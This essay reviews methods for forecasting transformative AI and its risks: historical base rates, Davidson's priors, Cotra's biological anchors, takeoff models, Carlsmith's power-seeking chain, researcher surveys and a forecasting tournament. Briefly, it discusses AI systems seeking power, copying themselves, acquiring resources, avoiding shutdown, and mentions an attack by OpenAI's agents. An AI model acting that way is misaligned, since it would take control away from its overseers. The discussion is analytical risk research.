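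Measured from 1870, American output per person has grown by about 2% a year, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the internet. None of them raised the rate for long, though growth might have slowed without them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort must grow by more than 5% a year to keep progress steady, and AI would have to add more than that to research effort before growth sped up.

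In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the debate over whether AI will transform society depends on such readings of history, and that computer scientists have no special expertise in them. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Both groups must decide whether a machine can be intelligent, how much of the past to use and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or slows down.

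Both groups have made bad forecasts by fitting a curve to the past. The historian Henry Adams applied the growth pattern of coal extraction to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such claims, prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to American internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but it is now about 92%.

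Fisher and Severini are right that no fact about today's chips settles which period of history to use. But they go too far in suggesting that the questions may never have answers, since people can check whether research is speeding up and whether companies adopt AI faster than they adopted computers. Fisher and Severini also warn that the belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that hold it will race to build AI first. How powerful people read history may therefore affect the outcome they are using it to predict.

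### From a base rate to a probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how to estimate a probability from this kind of history. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort people have put into the research and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

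Suppose she gave AGI a 1 in K chance in the first year. In the simplest version of the method, each year of failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so after n years the chance for the next year is 1/(n + K). With K = 300 and 70 years of failure, that is 1/370. To find the chance of another 20 years without success, she multiplies 369/370 by 370/371 and so on up to 388/389. Nearly everything cancels out, leaving 369/389, so the chance of success within 20 years is 20/389, or about 5%. In general, the chance of success within m more years is

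P = m / (n + m + K − 1)

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for people who know nothing about how likely success is. His rule is equivalent to setting K at 2, which gives 22%.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 1976, judged in 1956 | Chance by 2046, judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% |
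| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Someone who starts with a 1 in 300 chance of success hardly changes her estimate after 70 years of failure, because she expected failure. Her estimate therefore depends almost entirely on her starting assumption. Laplace's rule sets the starting assumption automatically, but the result is absurd. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years, or 99% if they had counted in months instead of years.

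Davidson therefore looks for evidence about K in other projects. A notable unsolved problem in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Eleven ambitious scientific projects that succeeded took a median of 75 years, though counting only successes makes such projects look easier than they are. He estimates that the yearly chance should be below 1 in 130 if history contains two changes as large as AGI would bring. He settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and calls all these arguments fairly weak.

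He also tried counting effort instead of years. In 2021 his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using the work of researchers and 15% using computing power. The last two were higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objects that neither a "first trial" at building AGI nor a probability for it makes sense. Davidson agrees that real research isn't a series of identical attempts, but argues that other ways of modelling it give similar answers once several decades have passed. He also acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that the method doesn't account for how close AI systems have come to AGI. Someone who has used a 2026 model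 knows far more about this than the person in isolation. The calculation also assumes that nobody has built AGI yet, but OpenAI claims that the AGI era has begun.

The method is still useful for working out what else a person must believe to hold a given forecast. To get 1% for the next 20 years from history alone, she would have to start with a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,900. If her forecast is 90%, almost all of her confidence must come from evidence about AI itself.

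### Base rates of harm

The accident rate of a technology often falls while its use grows. In the United States, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, and between one and two a century later. But yearly deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to more than 54,000 in 1972, because people drove so much more. A forecaster who correctly predicted that cars would become much safer could still have badly underestimated the number of deaths.

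Other damage stayed hidden for decades. Companies began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous gases. In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Ignorance explains less of the harm from leaded petrol. Workers making the lead additive died of lead poisoning soon after sales began in 1923, yet the United States did not fully ban it in fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

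Regulation usually came after many people had died. Steamboats began regular service in America in 1807, but Congress passed no safety law for them until 1838 and no effective one until 1852. Congress passed the law that led to national safety standards for cars in 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T. Governments moved faster on CFCs, agreeing on a treaty to limit them 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

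These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because people remember them for the serious damage involved and nobody has a complete list of technologies and the harms each one caused. People also forget false alarms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The cases show that a technology can be in wide use for decades before people discover or deal with its worst effects. An official who waits for clear evidence of harm should expect some damage first.

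Waiting has worked partly because each earlier technology did little enough damage that people could survive it and change the rules. Slow diffusion also gave governments time, but it would protect them less against harms that require only a capable model, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents.

None of the 24 technologies on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list has wiped out humanity, but this can't show that the next one is very unlikely to. If every such technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 80 out of 1,000 worlds would still have people after 24 of them. Historians in all 80 would count no extinctions, just as they would if technology were perfectly safe.

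Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of safety, because more worlds survive when technology is safe. Others think people can't treat their own existence as a lucky draw. Even if the first group is right, 24 survivals are too few to show that the risk is low. If each technology had a 12% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have about a 5% chance of surviving all 24. Smaller disasters and close calls are more informative because they leave witnesses who can count them, though a forecaster must judge how often a close call would have ended in extinction.

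## Models that build a forecast from assumed mechanisms

Some forecasters start from what people know about how AI improves, rather than from how long earlier research took. They split the question into parts that seem easier to estimate, such as how much computing an AI system needs and how fast computing gets cheaper, and combine the estimates.

Because forecasters are unsure about each part of a model, they usually give it a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer picks one value for each part, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If transformative AI arrives before 2050 in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecast is 40%. That figure depends on the ranges and the rule for combining them, both of which the forecaster chose.

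### Computing power and the brain

Forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, based on his estimate of when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computing it would take to train such a system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured this in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Her main formula was

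training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computing a model does per second of thinking. H is the number of seconds the model must work before it gets useful feedback. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the model.

Cotra put F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P at about 3 × 10^14. That implies roughly 10^13 examples, so training takes about 10^29 × H FLOP. The total is 10^29 FLOP if one second of work is enough for useful feedback, and about 30 million times larger if it takes a year. Her full calculation gave medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided her probability among seven possibilities.

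| What training a transformative model would take | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much computing as a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| A brain-sized model, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| A model with as many adjustable values as the human genome could store | 10% |
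| As much computing as all animal brains did during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

She then estimated how much computing developers could afford. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1% of the largest country's GDP. *Biological Anchors*, a commentary on her report, summarises the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

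### What happened to Cotra's inputs

It is too early to score the 2052 date, but we can check the growth rates behind it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares them with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. Their efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, while she had expected about 1.3-fold. Effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

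If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, Cotra's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, and a rate of 10.7-fold would reach it in about 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would raise Cotra's rate to about 8.3-fold, which would remove most of the difference between the two forecasts.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure how efficiently they would train a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers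 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

With Epoch's figures, a later version of the model gives a date of around 2030. This agrees with many current forecasts, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the forecasters have seen the same trends. If Cotra had used a faster rate in 2020, she might have found the early date implausible and adjusted something else.

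Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the brain estimates can move the forecast by decades, but the retrospective finds that dropping the stranger anchors hardly changes it. These findings can both be true, because the effect of a change depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the computing required delays AGI by about a year. Once spending reaches Cotra's limit, her assumptions imply growth of only about 1.8-fold a year, and the same increase delays AGI by about four years.

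The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of his criticism targets assumptions Cotra did not make. The retrospective finds that no such approach has appeared so far, though Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he valued the method for narrowing the range of plausible dates. The method may have failed at that too, since Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely.

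### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra left out the possibility that AI would help build better AI. Davidson added it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over work in AI research and the rest of the economy, which speeds up further improvements. The change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson also estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. This depends on how much more effective compute the second system needs, which nobody has measured. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the transition would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about four if it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's best guess was about three years, because he expected growth to speed up along the way.

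Whether the feedback speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, and each doubling of the total research ever done makes the software r doublings more efficient. Each doubling in efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.25, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates without limit. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows down. A forecaster who is unsure which value is right therefore can't tell whether to expect progress to accelerate or slow down. This calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress further.

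Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds investment. When investors spend part of the economy's output on chips and research, AI automates more tasks, which raises output and gives investors more to spend. GATE assumes that investors foresee the returns, so it is better at estimating how much investment would be profitable than at predicting what nervous lenders or governments will allow. Davidson and Epoch both used Cotra's approach to estimating how much computing power AGI needs, according to the AI Futures Project, so a mistake in that approach would affect all three models.

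The AI Futures Project built its first timelines model for *AI 2027*, its 2025 account of how AI might develop, and used METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main objection was to an option in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all later growth is

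5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. Growing from one hour to about 500 working years takes 20 doublings, or 44 months. Starting from under four seconds takes 30 doublings, but only four months longer. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add 50 months. In these runs, the forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the data on what AI could do in 2025 had little influence.

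The modellers had given this kind of faster-than-exponential growth a probability of roughly 45%. They argued that an AI able to do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length, so the trend must steepen at some point. That is a reason to expect some steepening, but it doesn't show that it has begun or that it is 10% per doubling. They also argued that publishing the least bad model available lets other people see its assumptions and improve on it, as titotal's criticism showed.

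Their replacement model, from December 2025, still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. They define the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition is more specific than "AGI", but outsiders may struggle to tell when a company has met it, since no company is likely to face that choice.

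### A small gain from the same kind of arithmetic

The economist Daron Acemoglu also built his forecast by splitting the economy into tasks, but found only a small effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect tasks making up about 20% of the American economy. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, and doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the three figures gives

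0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% in total over the decade.

The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from early experiments with AI assistants. Acemoglu kept these figures fixed, while in Davidson's model the share of tasks that AI can do rises until it reaches 100%. Acemoglu also left out large effects on scientific discovery, which he thought unlikely within ten years. The multiplication is a standard approximation for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI transformed most of the economy.

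In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. Their median estimate was that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times his figure. An increase that large should eventually appear in national statistics and would refute Acemoglu's estimate, but weak growth could not confirm it.

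### Multiplying a chain of conditions

Forecasters can also list everything that must happen for an outcome to occur, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

| Step, assuming all earlier steps happen | Probability |
|---|---|
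| People can build, and afford, AI that makes and carries out advanced plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This goes so far that humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

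If Carlsmith had made his probability for each of the first five steps ten percentage points higher, the result would have been 12%, and if he had made each ten points lower, it would have been 1.8%. Most people can't tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, so a careful reader could accept his reasoning and still reach any estimate in that range. He later raised his own estimate to about 10%.

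Longer chains are even more sensitive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten steps.

| Step by 2043, assuming earlier steps happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
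| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop progress | 70% |
| Advanced AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not stop progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Ten steps at 60% each would give 0.6%, close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer. Ten at 80% would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. Someone moderately more optimistic about each step would therefore get a forecast dozens of times higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is fair.

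### Do chains make everything look unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and overlooking other ways it could happen. She may also estimate each step almost as if it were independent of the others, even though success at the early steps should make her more confident about the later ones.

Ignoring these links can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 25% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But all ten steps together have a 60% chance if the problem is easy and almost none if it is hard, so the correct answer is about 30%, roughly fifty times higher. If the first step succeeds,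 the forecaster should raise her estimate for the second from 60% to about 80%, because success suggests that the problem is easy.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both mistakes by choosing steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI and by making later steps depend on earlier ones. They assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. They also think it would face a greater risk of war and regulation, since governments and rival countries would react. This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored the links between steps, though it doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount. The delays and pauses at AI companies in 2026 suggest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to take deliberate slowdown seriously.

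"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" relies on its definition to answer the objection that it leaves out some routes to transformative AGI. It counts AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so every route requires robots and low running costs. AI without robots might still transform most office work. The paper also points out that a system that did something catastrophic once would not have to be cheap or widely used. A government therefore can't treat the paper's 0.4% estimate as the chance that AI becomes dangerous by 2043.

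A chain can also make disaster look likely. If avoiding catastrophe requires ten safeguards to work, each with a 90% chance, multiplying gives a 35% chance of safety and a 65% chance of catastrophe. This calculation has the same weakness, because safeguards may fail or succeed together and people may find other safeguards.

### The average risk and the typical risk

Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people overlook the effect of being very unsure about each step that a risk depends on. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why nobody has found aliens. Suppose a risk depends on three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%. The average for each step is 37%, so the average risk is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. But the median risk is 0.1%. Most of the average comes from the one case in 27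 in which all three steps are certain.

Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In each of 5,000 simulations, he then picked one person's answer for each step at random. More than half of the simulations produced a risk below 3%, while about 5% produced a risk of 50% or more. The mean was about 9.6%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, from an average that gives much more weight to low answers.

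Picking answers at random also mixes optimists' answers with pessimists', as if each person's views on the six steps were unrelated. Keeping each person's six answers together raises the mean from 9.6% to about 17%. Much of the fall from the original estimate therefore came from separating each person's answers.

An official comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent needs the mean risk. In the three-step example, a measure that prevents a $100 billion disaster is worth up to about $5 billion, even though the typical case would justify only $100 million. Finding out which case applies before spending the money could be very valuable, so Bates is right to recommend more research on it.

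### Testing the parts

People could check Cotra's growth rates within five years, long before 2052. This is an advantage over a survey answer, because the check showed which part was wrong and how far correcting it would move the date. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that her 2020 model used a single path each for algorithmic progress and the price of computing, which made the forecast too confident. If she had used ranges, her simulations could have shown that the part she had studied least was one of the most important.

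Other parts of these models cannot be tested this way. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21. Both forecasts rely on this number, and the estimates differ by at least 100,000-fold. The higher estimate helps explain why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave affordable AGI only a 16% chance. Running either model another 10,000 times would not show which estimate is right.

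## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Cotra, Carlsmith and the other modellers filled gaps in their evidence with their own judgement, whereas surveys and tournaments collect the judgement of many people. Averaging these people's answers reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares, such as the American forecasters' belief that energy use would keep growing quickly.

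### What AI researchers expect

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal and asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them.

AI Impacts published the newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered the survey in December 2024, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

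| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters should change their estimates when they see new evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If researchers expect to give an earlier date in next year's survey, they should already have given an earlier date this year. Three changes in the same direction are only a hint that researchers react too slowly, since such a run would happen by chance one time in four.

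The researchers were also less sure than the dates suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast also gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028. AI probably reached that milestone early, given the length of software tasks that METR's tests now cover.

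In the 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

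The researchers were also divided over the pace of AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### Small changes in wording

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, the wording that moved the 2023 date by nearly 70 years. The date for an even chance fell from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098 in 2024, still 56 years after the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions explain part of it.

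One possible reason is that people asked about occupations picture particular jobs, such as surgeon or mathematician, and think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The later date might then reflect more careful thought, or it might reflect too much weight on whichever job respondents find hardest to imagine a machine doing. The survey can't show which, and a planner who used only one of the questions wouldn't know that the forecast depended on which question was asked.

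The format of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Answers to questions about harm depend just as much on definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without new safeguards. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85%.

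The 85% sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts results, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The 85% is also too high because the risks overlap. A single cyberattack could count under several headings.

### Who answers?

In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are.

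Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends its 2023 survey in the project's *FAQ*. The survey had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

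This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. But it also means that people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt how much expertise the figure reflects. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and it matters little for that whether the true median is 3% or 10%.

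Results can be very different when respondents are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Their mean estimate before the event was about 50%.

Employees of AI companies probably know the most about the newest models, but Portfolio.hu notes that the AI Impacts sample is likely to underrepresent them because their companies now publish less. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers said the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff have seen more of what the models can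 do, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees may become rich if their forecasts are right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend seconds on a question about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants in their 2022 tournament four months to consider such questions, and offered rewards for sharing their best arguments (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Of the 169 participants, 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at forecasting politics and economics over a year or so.

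The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. In the third stage they joined mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The table gives the final medians. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within a five-year period.

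| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups' probability estimates differed by a factor of two for a nuclear catastrophe and a factor of eight for extinction caused by AI. Both groups could study the history of nuclear weapons, but the AI disasters they were asked to judge have no precedent.

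Superforecasters and specialists in AI risk were not materially closer to agreement after four months of argument. Karger and colleagues say this is puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians. Two people who respect each other's judgement should both revise their views when they learn that they disagree, because each now knows that a sensible person read the evidence differently. Keeping their original views makes sense only if each side thinks the other's judgement is worth little on this subject. A superforecaster might suspect that people specialise in AI risk because they already fear it, and a specialist might think that a good record of forecasting elections is no help in understanding a new kind of machine.

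Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them by checking their forecasts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove that the long-range forecasts were wrong, since someone could reasonably expect AI to be safe for a few years and dangerous later.

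### The first 38 results

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that happened. Three were benchmark scores, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

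| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were less surprised. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65:1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to a single test. Each result alone favours the specialists' view by only 2:1 to 4:1.

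The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for specialists. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

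Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. Models also beat most of the experts who forecast energy costs, so anyone who pays for expert forecasts of a measured quantity would do well to check them against a trend line first.

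### Does a good record show whom to believe?

A government choosing between estimates of 0.38% and 3% would want to know which forecasters have been right before. The tournament made it possible to check, because the same people answered short-range and long-range questions. If the most accurate forecasters on the first 38 questions had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, officials would have had some reason to prefer the low estimates.

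The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Participants with good records were on both sides of the disagreement about those risks. This is the tournament's most important result for long-range decisions, because most of the case for trusting forecasters about 2100 rests on their accuracy over shorter periods, and here that evidence did not favour either side.

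The result isn't conclusive. With 169 people, a real correlation of about 0.15 could easily go undetected, and 38 questions are a noisy measure of anyone's skill. The participants' scores were also close together, so they may have differed too little in skill for a correlation to show. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

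Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction, and the correlation would not have shown that it does.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find the cause of the disagreement. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. In this kind of project, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what to test and work together to find the source of their dispute.

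The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at around 90%, so the sceptics' low estimates did not simply reflect a failure to take AI seriously.

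Participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found was independent testers concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 resembles part of that crux, but the sceptics had said in advance that even the full crux would not change their minds much.

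The remaining disagreement was mostly about how the world works. Sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that change would be slow enough for people to respond, and that such an unusual claim needed strong evidence. The worried group thought that people were about to build something more capable than themselves without knowing how to control it, and that strong evidence was needed to show this was safe. The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes involving AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their dispute about 2100 was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong.

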